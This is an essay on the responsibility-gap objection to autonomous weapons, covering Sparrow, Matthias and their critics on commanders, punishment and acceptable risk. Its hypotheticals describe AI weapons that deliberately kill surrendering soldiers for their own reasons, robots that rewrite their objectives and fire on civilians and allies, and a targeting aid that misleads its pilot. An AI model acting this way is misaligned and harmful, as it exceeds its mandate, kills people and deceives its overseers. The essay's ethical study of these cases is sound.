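# Robert Sparrow's responsibility argument against killer robots, and the replies to it

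## Matthias's and Sparrow's arguments that no one would be responsible

"Killer robots" are autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. One of the best-known objections to them is that if such a weapon kills people it should not have killed, there may be nobody we could justly hold responsible, and it is wrong to fight a war on those terms. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, gave this argument its standard form in *Killer Robots* (2007). Andreas Matthias, who worked at the computing centre of the University of Kassel, had already made a similar claim in *The responsibility gap* (2004) about machines that learn, from elevators to robot pets. The title of his paper gave the debate its name.

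### Just war and the conditions of responsibility

Just war theorists seek a position between pacifism and the view that morality does not apply in war. They traditionally divide the subject in two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* explains. *Jus ad bellum* concerns the decision to go to war. *Jus in bello* concerns how to fight, regardless of which side is right to be fighting. It usually comprises a rule of discrimination (intentionally attack only military objectives, never civilians), a rule of proportionality (do not cause unintended harm out of proportion to the military advantage) and a rule of necessity (use the least harmful means that will achieve the objective). Responsibility is not one of these rules, so Sparrow's main premise is an addition to them, or at least a claim about what they presuppose.

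The other set of ideas comes from moral philosophy. Philosophers usually accept two conditions for praising or blaming someone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). Under the control condition, people are responsible only for what was in some sense under their control. Under the epistemic condition, they are responsible only for what they knew or should have foreseen. Suppose a man presses a button that he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and the woman standing on it falls and breaks her arm. He pressed the button freely, but it seems wrong to blame him because he didn't know what it would do. It no longer seems wrong if his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he ignored a warning sign above the button.

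### Matthias's learning machines

Matthias observes that we have a workable rule for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for the results as long as the machine does what its maker specified, and the maker is responsible when it doesn't. If I burn my house down with a candle, I am at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The rule rests on the control condition. By telling the operator in the manual what the machine will do, the maker transfers control of it, and therefore responsibility, to the operator.

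A machine that keeps learning after delivery upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator in an office tower that studies traffic and adjusts its own settings to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive standing on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and the company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own program since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented this delay. The delay is also not a defect in the usual sense, because the elevator is designed to learn by trial and error. Even with a mathematical proof that the elevator will eventually reach the shortest average wait, nobody could predict what it will do on a particular day. Matthias grants in a note that the manufacturer may be at fault for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but he treats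 that as separate from responsibility for this delay.

Matthias thinks the loss of control has been gradual. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect all of it. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers have to infer what that is by testing it. If the network also learns while in use, it changes after the tests. A human supervisor often can't help, because the machine is too fast or has information that the supervisor lacks. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to assume responsibility for them. These cases are more than bad luck because someone would have been responsible if a person had done the same thing, for example if a human attendant had deliberately kept the elevator away from the 34th floor.

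Matthias considers it unrealistic to stop building these machines and calls for legal and moral ways of dealing with the gap. His paper hardly discusses weapons, mentioning missile targeting systems only once, in a list that also includes electronic pets. Vallor and Vierkant (2024) point out in *Find the Gap* that the kind of machine he had in mind has since become common.

### The bombing of the surrendering soldiers

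Sparrow's subject is narrower than Matthias's. In the interview *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, Sparrow (2010) described three situations that people tend to confuse. In the first, a person operates a drone by remote control, does the killing and bears the responsibility. In the second, a robot merely reacts to its surroundings. However sophisticated its computer, it is like a landmine, and responsibility lies with whoever laid it, ordered it or designed it. Sparrow's argument applies only to the third, where we would want to say that the robot itself decided to kill someone. He added that no military robot of the time came anywhere near this.

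On Sparrow's account, a robot decides only if its actions rest on reasons, and those reasons depend on the machine's own "beliefs", "desires" and "values", which it can revise from experience. Writers on AI such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec had predicted machines with abilities beyond our own. Sparrow considers what would follow if they were right, without trying to show that anyone can build such a machine.

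Sparrow's test case is an aircraft directed by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The bombing is not the result of a targeting error or confused orders. The machine knows the situation and the likely consequences, and it has reasons for what it does. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it wants to frighten the troops looking on, or to avenge other robots that the enemy destroyed. Sparrow adds in a note that the machine need not have these thoughts explicitly. They may be an observer's way of describing a complicated calculation, and an army could plausibly program in an objective, such as attacking enemy morale, that leads to this result. A human pilot who did the same would immediately face a charge of war crimes, and Sparrow asks who should be charged in this case.

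The details matter because if the aircraft had misread a white flag, the case would involve a faulty weapon, a problem we have long experience with.

### Why someone has to be responsible

Sparrow's premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be held morally and legally responsible, not just causally responsible, for the deaths of enemies killed in it, and for civilian deaths in particular. His main ground is respect for the enemy. He argues that if nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to take an enemy's life, or could be made to, we are treating the enemy like vermin. Here he cites Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre", which traces the rules of war to what we owe other people as persons. Sparrow also argues that the relatives of the dead have a claim to know why the deaths happened, including who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. He adds that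 the rules of war must apply to someone, because an order to distinguish soldiers from civilians makes sense only if somebody has to carry it out and is answerable for mistakes. Finally, courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify anyone responsible, and Sparrow expects that this would have disastrous effects on how people fight.

These are good reasons, but I doubt they are all reasons for the same thing. The relatives want answerability, which means having someone who can rightly be asked to explain and justify what happened, whether or not that person is to blame. A prosecutor needs blameworthiness, which requires fault. An officer might satisfy the relatives without giving the prosecutor a case. Sparrow uses the word "responsible" throughout. Some critics reject the premise altogether.

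Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, especially in war, and that no one can justly be held responsible for some deaths. He calls these deaths regrettable but inevitable failures of justice. His premise counts against a weapon only if its nature makes it "typically impossible" to identify or hold individuals responsible for the casualties it causes. He suggests that this is also part of what is wrong with weapons of mass destruction and anti-personnel mines, because nobody takes responsibility for who in particular gets killed.

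That last comparison, with weapons of mass destruction and mines, gives the premise little support, so the premise depends on the other grounds. A note in the same article concedes that we readily blame whoever uses a weapon of mass destruction for all the deaths, since that person should have expected them and there is no other plausible candidate. In his interview, Sparrow also held the people behind mines responsible.

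### The programmer, the commander and the machine

The aircraft presumably was not meant to behave like this, but Sparrow argues that it is fair to blame its designers and programmers only if they were negligent, and they may not have been. They may have warned the buyers that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on the risk. More importantly, part of what makes a machine autonomous is that it learns and chooses for itself, and so can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares holding them responsible for those choices to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

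The remaining candidate is the officer who ordered the mission, whom armed forces themselves prefer to hold responsible. Sparrow accepts this answer for existing weapons. An officer who orders long-range artillery to fire knows that shells sometimes land off target, and remains responsible when they kill people nobody was aiming at. Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons are different because they choose their own targets. Their autonomy can't just be a kind of unpredictability, since militaries want smart weapons because they expect them to hit the right target more reliably. The officer's orders influence the weapon's choice without determining it, so the more truly the machine chooses, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for the result.

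The argument depends most on this step, which Sparrow admits he cannot fully explain. He says the sense in which the machine "could" have attacked a different target must "remain somewhat mysterious", because explaining it would mean solving the problem of free will. Several of his critics start from the obvious reply that an officer who launches a weapon that makes its own decisions is responsible for taking that risk.

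Sparrow thinks that a machine could be morally responsible only if it were a proper object of praise or blame, and therefore of reward or punishment. Punishing it need not be possible in practice, since a murderer who gets away is still guilty, but we have to be able to imagine it. On his view, nothing we did to a robot would be punishment unless it suffered in a way that we found morally compelling. This applies to docking its wages if it had any, locking it up, sending electric shocks through its damage sensors or destroying it. A grieving relative who asked whether the robot had suffered enough would not be satisfied to hear that its gears needed oil. If we later learned that the robot was innocent, we would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation.

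A machine that met this standard would be a full moral person. Sending it to war to spare our soldiers would then have little point, because its death would matter as much as theirs. Sparrow believes that no machine will ever meet the standard, though his argument requires only that none will for the foreseeable future. The link between punishment and suffering is more doubtful. Sparrow concedes in a note that punishment may not require suffering if its aim is to reform offenders.

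### Child soldiers

Sparrow uses child soldiers to show how a robot could be too independent for its commander to answer for it, yet unable to answer for itself. Children make real decisions in battle, so the adults who command them do not fully control them. But children do not grasp the full moral meaning of what they do, or the connection between a punishment and their crime, so it is not appropriate to punish them. When child armies fought in Angola and Liberia, he writes, they killed civilians without anyone being responsible for the deaths. He adds that this is neither the only thing wrong with sending children to war nor the main one.

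Sparrow generalizes from this to a scale. At the bottom are things with little or no autonomy, which play only a causal part in what happens, so any responsibility passes to whoever put them there. At the top are full moral agents, who answer for themselves. Between the two is a region, with blurry boundaries, for beings whose inner states work as ends of their own. What they do can no longer be attributed to the people who set them in motion, but they are not developed enough as moral agents to bear responsibility for it. Sparrow says that in practice we try to eliminate this region by treating everything as though it fell above or below it. He finds it easy to imagine robots entering the region from below and hard to imagine them leaving it at the top.

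The comparison with child soldiers does show that the middle region wasn't invented for robots. How much more it helps depends on whether the adults who conscript the children are responsible for what the children do. Sparrow holds that even the person who conscripts them seems to be responsible only for the conscription, not for what they then do in battle. I suspect that many people would blame that person for both.

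### How much the argument claims

Sparrow's conclusion that no one would be responsible does not cover existing weapons. He also accepts that requiring a person to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. The US Army was then planning a largely robotic force, the Future Combat Systems project, and its programme manager assured Sparrow that humans would keep the final say. Sparrow did not expect this to last, because combat is becoming too fast for human reactions and an enemy can attack the radio link between a weapon and its overseer. Once one country has weapons that can fire without approval, every other country has a strong incentive to follow. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may be relying on an AI system to tell friend from foe, and if that system is wrong, or even deliberately misleading, the question of who is responsible arises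 again.

Sparrow accepts that armies could rule that the commanding officer is responsible for whatever the machine does. But the officer may then be punished for something outside the officer's control. Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who takes the blame. By 2010 he thought that if armies do use weapons with something close to genuine intelligence, we must accept the unfairness to officers and insist on strict liability for commanders, meaning liability without any need to prove fault. The alternative was to refuse to use the weapons and keep a human in the loop, but he thought military pressures made that unlikely.

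### Two arguments, two mechanisms

Later writers connected Sparrow's paper to Matthias's. Sparrow's article and its notes do not cite Matthias or use the phrase "responsibility gap", but recent writers often present the article as an application of Matthias's argument. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes Sparrow as having "extended" the argument to weapons, and *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has him applying it. Vincent Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead cites Sparrow as the main source for the "responsibility gap". Sparrow was already working on the paper in April 2002, the date of the programme manager's email, and he consulted several of his web sources that August. Matthias published in 2004. When Sparrow did use the phrase, in *Robots and respect* (2016), he credited it to the philosopher Heather Roff, who had drawn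 on Matthias.

Matthias and Sparrow also give different reasons for thinking that nobody is responsible. Matthias argues that people lose the ability to predict and control what the machine does. He says it does not matter whether AI is "real" intelligence, because the gap concerns the human side of the relationship. Sparrow's argument depends on the machine's status. He holds that an autonomous agent originates its own acts, so we cannot pass responsibility for them to anyone else, though he allows in a note that others can share some of it by helping or by creating the circumstances.

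Sparrow sometimes talks like Matthias, as when he says that programmers could neither control nor predict the outcome. But for Sparrow, unpredictability is not enough to remove responsibility, or the artillery officer would not be responsible, and it is not necessary either. He remarks that a child assassin might be a more reliable way of killing a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, and the problem of responsibility would remain. Matthias's elevator is the opposite case, because its behaviour surprises everyone but nobody needs to suppose that it has purposes of its own.

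The arguments therefore apply to different machines. Matthias's applies to a great deal of ordinary machine learning, but it loses force wherever engineers can make a system predictable enough for someone to answer for it. Sparrow's would hold even if machines were perfectly predictable, but it covers only machines that are agents in a demanding sense. Sparrow later stressed this limit. In 2016 he wrote that his argument probably depends on a richer idea of autonomy than the one usual in debates about weapons, and that at least some of the autonomous weapons then in development seemed likely to have no agency at all. He thought those weapons arguably just carry out the intentions of the people who command their use.

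## The reply that a person, or the machine, is responsible after all

Sparrow thinks that people who send children into battle are responsible for sending them but not for the killings that follow, and that officers who deploy autonomous weapons are in much the same position. Simpson and Müller reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015) that he is wrong about the children. Their example is Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them soldiers. Kony and his adult lieutenants armed the children, put them under extreme psychological pressure and led them into actions where unjust killings were likely. Simpson and Müller think Kony and his lieutenants are unambiguously responsible for those killings.

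Kony also intended unjust killing, which might make the example too easy. But Simpson and Müller think negligence would be enough to make someone responsible. If you give a learner the car keys and don't go along, you are negligent and responsible for what happens, even if the learner can very nearly drive. Similarly, weapons require technical and moral competence, and whoever gives them to someone without it is responsible for the misuse. For robots, those responsible will usually include senior officers and politicians.

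Simpson and Müller accept that some killings fall into Sparrow's middle region. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed James Bulger, a British toddler. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the killing, no one was fully responsible for it. But an army arms its robots and sends them out to kill, which nobody had done with those boys.

This is a good answer to Sparrow when the weapon isn't competent enough for its job, but it is less convincing when the weapon is. Simpson and Müller say that a driving test establishes when learners are competent enough to be responsible for their own driving. If an army tests a robot just as thoroughly and finds that it tells soldiers from civilians better than human troops do, deploying it no longer looks negligent. But the robot, unlike the driver, does not become responsible by passing the test. For simpler weapons, whose goals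 the programmers have fixed, Simpson and Müller themselves accept that some wrongful deaths may be nobody's fault, and argue that a just war can permit this.

### What a commander controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, offers a reply that does not depend on negligence. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a responsibility gap would be a serious problem and that responsibility requires control, but he denies that the commander lacks control. In his main case, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for such targets. The drone makes decisions, but only in the thin sense that a driverless car decides to stop at a red light.

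Himmelreich's definition of control, which he calls "robust tracking control", says that you control whether an outcome occurs if there is an order you can give such that:

1. if you gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
2. if you did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

The outcome has to track the order, so an order that only makes the outcome more likely is not enough. Himmelreich leaves open which situations count as relevantly similar. He chooses a demanding definition because it concedes more to Sparrow's side than a weak one would.

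He starts with an easy case, Command 1, in which a commander orders a weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time, and it does. A reliable weapon would bomb the compound whenever the commander gave this order, and only then. The commander therefore controls the bombing, even though a machine carries it out.

In Command 2, the commander orders the weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, with no communication during the mission. The weapon finds a target that it must attack immediately or not at all. It attacks, and the target turns out to be legitimate. The commander does not control whether the weapon bombs this target, because in similar situations the same order would have led it to bomb something else, or nothing. Himmelreich calls the bombing of this target a particular outcome. The commander does control what Himmelreich calls a probabilistic outcome,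 which is that the weapon goes out and bombs either some target or none.

But surely the commander is responsible for the bombing that actually happened? Himmelreich points out that the following three claims can't all be true:

1. The commander does not control the particular outcome.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the particular outcome.

Philosophers have rejected each of these claims. Against the first, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use a weaker idea of control, on which the commander does seem to control the particular bombing. Others reject the second claim. Some of them believe in moral luck, so they think we can be responsible for outcomes beyond our control. Others think it is enough if the person controlled something that led to the outcome, which is close to what Simpson and Müller say about the learner's car keys. Himmelreich rejects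 the third claim and holds that the commander is responsible for the probabilistic outcome.

To make this easier to accept, Himmelreich describes a case called Random Killing. A killer has two people at his mercy and a machine that will kill exactly one of them at random. He turns it on, and one of them dies. He controlled whether one of them would die but not which one, yet nobody would excuse him for that reason. Himmelreich thinks we can still say that the killer is responsible for that victim's death, as long as we understand that his responsibility rests on his control over whether one of the two died.

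The killer wanted somebody dead, whereas the commander hoped that nobody would be killed wrongly. Himmelreich addresses this difference with his last case, Failed Rescue. The leader of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber who will otherwise die. The climber and one of the rescuers die. The leader has to answer for the decision and may owe an apology, even if the decision was right. Whether the leader is also blameworthy depends on further facts, such as whether the order was reckless.

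Responsibility also has an epistemic condition, and a commander might have control without being able to foresee the harm. Himmelreich thinks this lack of foresight is unlikely to excuse anyone. No soldier or machine is perfect at telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, and armed forces will test these weapons and tell commanders how often they fail. He says the same about a robot that attacks illegitimate targets on purpose, like the one in Sparrow's example, because the commander takes that risk too.

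### Whether control over a risk is enough

Himmelreich's definition of control probably adds nothing to the fact that the commander decided to deploy the weapon. Once on patrol, a weapon will bomb either some target or none. Controlling the probabilistic outcome is therefore the same as controlling whether the weapon goes out, and Sparrow never denied that commanders control that. Random Killing is different because the killer's order guarantees a death, whereas a commander's order does not guarantee that anyone will die wrongly. By Himmelreich's definition, the commander does not control whether the weapon bombs surrendering soldiers, since in most similar situations it wouldn't bomb them.

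One way to repair this is to use Himmelreich's further claim that the commander controls a risk of harm. This is more than control over deployment because the size of the risk depends on the weapon, and it matters more when there are many missions. Suppose a weapon has a 1% chance of killing someone wrongly on each mission, independently of the others. An officer who orders one mission will probably kill nobody wrongly. A government that orders 500 has a chance of 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or more than 99%, of at least one wrongful killing. Except for its motives, the government is in almost the same position as the killer with the random machine. So Himmelreich's argument seems stronger against the people who adopt a weapon than against the officer who sends it out on a particular day, though he set out to discuss the officer.

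A further problem is that Himmelreich's commander is responsible for taking a risk, while Sparrow wants someone to be responsible for the deaths. Suppose two commanders send identical weapons on identical patrols, and one weapon bombs surrendering soldiers while the other returns without firing. Himmelreich does not claim that the result affects how responsible the commanders are. They took the same risk, so they seem to be responsible for the same thing, even though only one commander's weapon killed anyone.

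Whether this matters depends on why we want someone to be responsible. One of Sparrow's reasons is that the relatives of the dead are owed an explanation. When an artillery shell lands off target, he accepts the officer's explanation of why it was worth firing, and doesn't require anyone to explain why it hit a particular house. A commander whose drone misread a white flag can give the same sort of explanation. But in Sparrow's example, the aircraft had a reason for bombing these particular men, perhaps that guarding them would be a burden, and the commander did not share that reason. The commander could therefore give the relatives only part of the explanation they are owed. A prosecutor might have no case against the commander, since a careful commander could be answerable without being guilty of anything.

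Sparrow partly anticipated this kind of reply in his note on weapons of mass destruction. He says we blame whoever uses one because the deaths were likely and there is no other plausible candidate for blame, but that neither may be true of an autonomous weapon. He has a point about likelihood, since anyone who drops a nuclear bomb on a city knows it will kill civilians, whereas a good robot might rarely do so. Himmelreich shows only that the commander can foresee that a wrongful killing might happen, which is also true when an officer sends out a well-trained human soldier.

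The point about other candidates is weaker. The obvious other candidate is the robot, but Sparrow argues at length that the robot can't be responsible, so he has to explain why it should take the commander's place. His answer has to be that an agent that chooses for itself breaks the link to whoever gave the order, even if the agent can't answer for the choice. This is the main point on which he and these critics disagree. Examples involving ordinary soldiers don't settle it, because soldiers can answer for what they do.

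### Command responsibility

Under the military law doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The political scientist Heather Roff has argued that this doctrine would not work for robots. In *Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots*, she imagines that in 2034 the United States launches its first large assault with fully autonomous robots, and several of them rewrite their objectives and start firing on civilians and friendly troops. Roboticists tell her that the commander is responsible, because somebody gave the robots permission to act. Roff replies that the doctrine requires knowledge and control, and that the way learning machines are programmed leaves the commander with neither.

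Roff also rejects strict liability for commanders, because it would "vitiate the entire doctrine". The doctrine convicts commanders for their own failures, which prosecutors would not have to prove under strict liability. She is firmer on this than Sparrow, who by 2010 was willing to accept strict liability if armies insisted on using these weapons.

Writers disagree about which side Roff is on. Himmelreich cites her 2013 chapter "Responsibility, Liability, and Lethal Autonomous Robots" as a statement of the responsibility gap argument, and also as one of the works suggesting that the commander may be responsible. He cites neighbouring pages of it for the view that the commander has control and for the opposite view. He explains in a note that the chapter is about legal responsibility and considers the commander as only one option among several. That is a weak reason to count her as a critic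 of Sparrow. She is on his side, with a legal version of the argument. Her abstract supports Sparrow's conclusion, and New America's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* (2015) quotes her as worrying that with such weapons "suddenly everything becomes an accident".

Roff's argument is legal and Himmelreich's is moral, so both could be right. Knowing that a type of weapon sometimes goes wrong might be enough to make an officer answerable, but it is not the same as knowing about a crime. Human Rights Watch (2015) also found serious legal obstacles to holding commanders liable.

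Others think the law is better prepared than this. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points to the doctrine of innocent agency, under which a person can commit a crime by using someone else to carry it out. For example, a woman might mix poison with sugar and use her ten-year-old son to give it to her husband. The doctrine would cover a commander who wanted the surrendering soldiers dead and used a robot to kill them. It does not cover Sparrow's case, in which no human wanted them dead.

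Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, uses a real crime to defend command responsibility. Steven Green, an American private serving in Iraq, left his post with other soldiers. They raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. Green was obviously to blame, but Schieman argues that his superiors were culpable too. The Army had waived his criminal record so that he could enlist. He had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill, and on a mental health form he gave his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis". His superiors should not have left him on duty. Schieman concludes that commanders share responsibility for violence by any person or machine they have reason to think can't kill discriminately. On this view, robots are sophisticated tools, and the humans who use them are responsible.

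The case shows that commanders can share the blame for a killing they neither ordered nor wanted. But Green's superiors had plenty of warning, and the commander of a well-tested robot might have none. Schieman also says that Green's blame is more or less independent of theirs. If so, we can't assume that his share would have passed to them had he been a machine, and Sparrow's claim is that no one would bear that share.

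### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept nearly everything Sparrow says, including that someone must be responsible, that it can't be the programmer or the robot, and that it would be unfair simply to blame the commander. They propose that somebody senior, such as a president or a general, volunteer to sign a "blank check", publicly accepting blame and punishment for whatever the robots do, as a condition of holding high office. They compare this person to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for the officers' actions even when nobody can trace those actions to the captain. If no one is willing to sign, they argue, the army should not use the robots.

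Champagne and Tonkens's proposal has some merit as a policy, because a president who might go to prison for what the robots do has a strong reason to check them carefully. But consent doesn't seem to create guilt. If a man volunteers to serve a murderer's sentence, and the court lets him, he has still not murdered anyone. Champagne and Tonkens themselves describe the proposal as scapegoating without the arbitrariness. They answer that someone can be morally responsible for an act without being causally connected to it. That may be true of the duty to answer for what happened or to pay compensation, which people can take on by agreement, but it is much harder to believe about deserving punishment.

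### Whether the machine can be responsible

Sparrow's robot makes its own decisions and yet is not responsible for them. Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, thinks this is incoherent. In a shorter version of the argument, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, he says that a weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or it isn't. If it isn't, the people who made and used it are responsible to the extent that they should have foreseen the harm and could have acted otherwise. Any harm that none of them could have foreseen is an ordinary accident. If the weapon is an agent, it is responsible for what it does, and it may also have rights, so reprogramming it or making it fight our wars could seriously wrong it. Robillard also worries that talk of a responsibility gap encourages designers and officers to think that nothing was their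 fault.

Children are a problem for this argument. A ten-year-old makes genuine decisions without being fully responsible for them, so that combination is coherent. Robillard even says that a weapon with some autonomy of its own would be responsible in proportion to that autonomy. But if autonomy comes in degrees, a weapon could have only a little, and we would still need to know who bears the rest of the responsibility. His argument works better against people who think that any weapon with a learning algorithm creates a responsibility gap, since they have to explain why such a weapon is more than a complicated tool.

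The most direct reply to Sparrow is that we could punish the robot. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, starts from the idea that a robot able to deal with people in a war would have to learn from moral criticism. Such a robot would therefore need what the essay calls "machine guilt", an internal state that represents that it has done wrong and how seriously, and that makes it revise how it judges possible actions. The state need not be painful. A robot that can recognize criticism, admit fault and change would then deserve blame, at least within the area it was trained for.

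The essay concedes that punishment, strictly speaking, must harm the one punished. It proposes something similar, written "punishment*", such as disabling or destroying the robot in a way that expresses condemnation. This could teach the robot, deter others and show the enemy that we take their deaths seriously. If anyone is dissatisfied because the robot doesn't suffer, the essay treats that as a reason to doubt their motives.

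Some evidence suggests that people might accept a robot as a culprit. The essay describes an experiment in which people had to find at least seven items in a game judged by a robot called Robovie, which researchers were secretly controlling. Everyone found enough, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Afterwards 65% of them held the robot accountable to some degree, and none said the same of a vending machine. But a bereaved family might not react to a killer robot as these people did to a robot that cheated them out of a win in a game. The experiment also doesn't show that the robot deserved any blame.

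The proposal targets a real weakness in Sparrow's argument, because he admits that punishment meant to reform an offender may not require suffering. But the essay also admits that engineers could build the robots to correct themselves, without punishment, as soon as we told them they had done wrong. Punishing such a robot would not help reform it. The punishment would be for the benefit of the people watching, and Sparrow could fairly ask whether destroying a machine that feels nothing gives the relatives of the dead what they are owed.

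## The reply that a just war does not need someone to blame for every death

A critic of Sparrow can ask why a just war needs someone to blame for every death, rather than try to find that person. Simpson and Müller do this in the second half of their paper, which concerns robots whose programmers have fixed their goals. They model their answer on how we already treat bridges and medicines, which sometimes kill people without anyone being to blame.

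### The tolerance level

No bridge can survive everything, so somebody has to decide how reliable it should be, given its cost, how useful it is, what happens if it fails and who would suffer. Simpson and Müller call the required reliability the "tolerance level". For example, a bridge might have to stand for 100 years, at temperatures from −20 to +50 °C, through earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 and under vehicles of up to 5 tons.

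Suppose a bridge collapses and people die. If someone drove a 7-ton truck over it, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But perhaps everyone did their job, and the river rose after the kind of rain we expect once in 300 years. Building a bridge to withstand that would have used money that could do more good elsewhere. The deaths are then no one's fault, just as when lightning kills somebody.

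One bad outcome doesn't show whether a drug is good enough. Mefloquine, which protects against malaria, can cause hallucinations. Suppose the standard is that at most 1 in 1,000 patients should hallucinate, and a patient called Andy does. We can't tell whether the drug meets the standard until we know how many other patients hallucinated. If the drug meets it, the company isn't blameworthy, because it did everything it was morally required to do. It may still be responsible in a weaker sense, and owe Andy compensation.

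Simpson and Müller apply the same scheme to robots. Public authorities have to decide how reliably a robot must avoid attacking non-combatants, and license only robots that pass thorough tests. Engineers have to build robots that meet the standard, and commanders have to use them only in the conditions it covers. Anyone who neglects one of these duties is blameworthy for the deaths that result. But if the standard allows one non-combatant death for every 100 combatants attacked, the robots will still kill some non-combatants when everyone does their duty, and no one will be blameworthy for those deaths.

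Those civilians had a right not to be killed. Simpson and Müller answer with Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. If you turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one, you infringe the one worker's right to life, but you violate it only if you ought not to have turned the trolley. On their view, a killing in war is unjust only if it violates the victim's right, so they need to show that an army may morally use imperfectly reliable robots.

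### Putting civilians at risk

There is a good argument that the risk from killer robots differs from the risk of crossing a bridge. People who cross a bridge benefit from it and accept a small risk. When country B sends robots into country A, B's soldiers are safer, but A's civilians face a new danger that they haven't accepted. Simpson and Müller compare this to a *Wind in the Willows* world in which only Toads have cars. The Rats, Badgers and Moles don't benefit from the cars but risk being run over, so whenever that happens somebody is to blame, usually a Toad.

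Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman to work out when imposing a risk is unfair. In the example, each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so we should expect 40 deaths. Policies E and F are Lenman's, and Simpson and Müller add G and H.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
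| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | No risk for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they would be if we did nothing. They can fairly object that we are endangering them to make others safer. F fails Lenman's "Precaution Thesis", which requires whoever imposes a risk to take all reasonable precautions, and to do so in a way that each affected person has reason to accept.

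G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer than doing nothing would, and nobody is worse off under G than under E. H would be fairer than G, since it treats everyone alike and the same number of people would die. Simpson and Müller think we must choose H if we can. If we can't, rejecting G would mean leaving people in danger for the sake of equality.

They argue that robots could be like G. The risk to B's soldiers disappears and the risk to A's civilians falls. Nothing like H is available, because the robots take the soldiers out of danger but not the civilians. The right comparison for the civilians is with the danger from an all-human army, and not with peacetime. A dam exposes the villagers below it to a new risk, since it might burst, but they still benefit if floods would otherwise have drowned more of them. Simpson and Müller arrive at two conditions:

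1. The risk to non-combatants must be lower than it would be with an all-human force.
2. The risk must be as low as is technologically feasible.

Simpson and Müller argue that engineers must build a robot that never attacks a civilian if they can, but that otherwise the best they can do is good enough. They add that the law might still require perfection, because strict liability would give armies and manufacturers a strong incentive to be careful.

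This argument is better than one that only counts deaths. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots are justified if they kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Sparrow objects in *Robots and respect* that Arkin treats the number of deaths as all that matters. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't defend himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. Simpson and Müller don't rely on the total, because they want to justify the robots to each civilian, so their first condition has to hold for each civilian and not just on average. Suppose a robot halves the risk to most people but often mistakes a metal pipe for a rifle. The average risk might fall while plumbers are left in the same position as the unlucky million in F.

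The comparison with a dam also makes robots look better than it should, because floods are natural and country B's army isn't. Sparrow makes a similar point about claims that civilians would consent to robots. The attacker is in effect telling them that it will risk their lives with either robots or soldiers, so their preference for robots is hardly free consent. This matters less if B would be entitled to send soldiers, since the civilians would then face the greater risk anyway. It matters most if B would not have gone to war without robots, because the civilians would then have had peace. Simpson and Müller say the worry that robots make war too easy is serious, but they don't resolve it. They sum up their position as "Regulate; don't ban," and claim only that their conditions are necessary for using robots justly, not that they are sufficient.

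### Whether real weapons would meet the first condition

Simpson and Müller also leave open whether robots in general would be safer for civilians than human soldiers. Arkin expects they would be, and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey expects the opposite. But Simpson and Müller think some robots could meet their conditions. The easiest cases are in the air, underwater and in space, where there are few civilians, but Simpson and Müller also mention armoured vehicles, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures.

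Sparrow largely agrees. He thinks robots might be better than people at telling military targets from civilian ones in restricted settings like these. He does not expect this in crowded cities in the foreseeable future, because a machine would have to understand a lot about the situation. For example, men in some places carry guns as a matter of honour, and an old tank may be in a playground for children to climb on. Even away from cities, a sensor might not distinguish a badly wounded soldier lying alone from one waiting in ambush.

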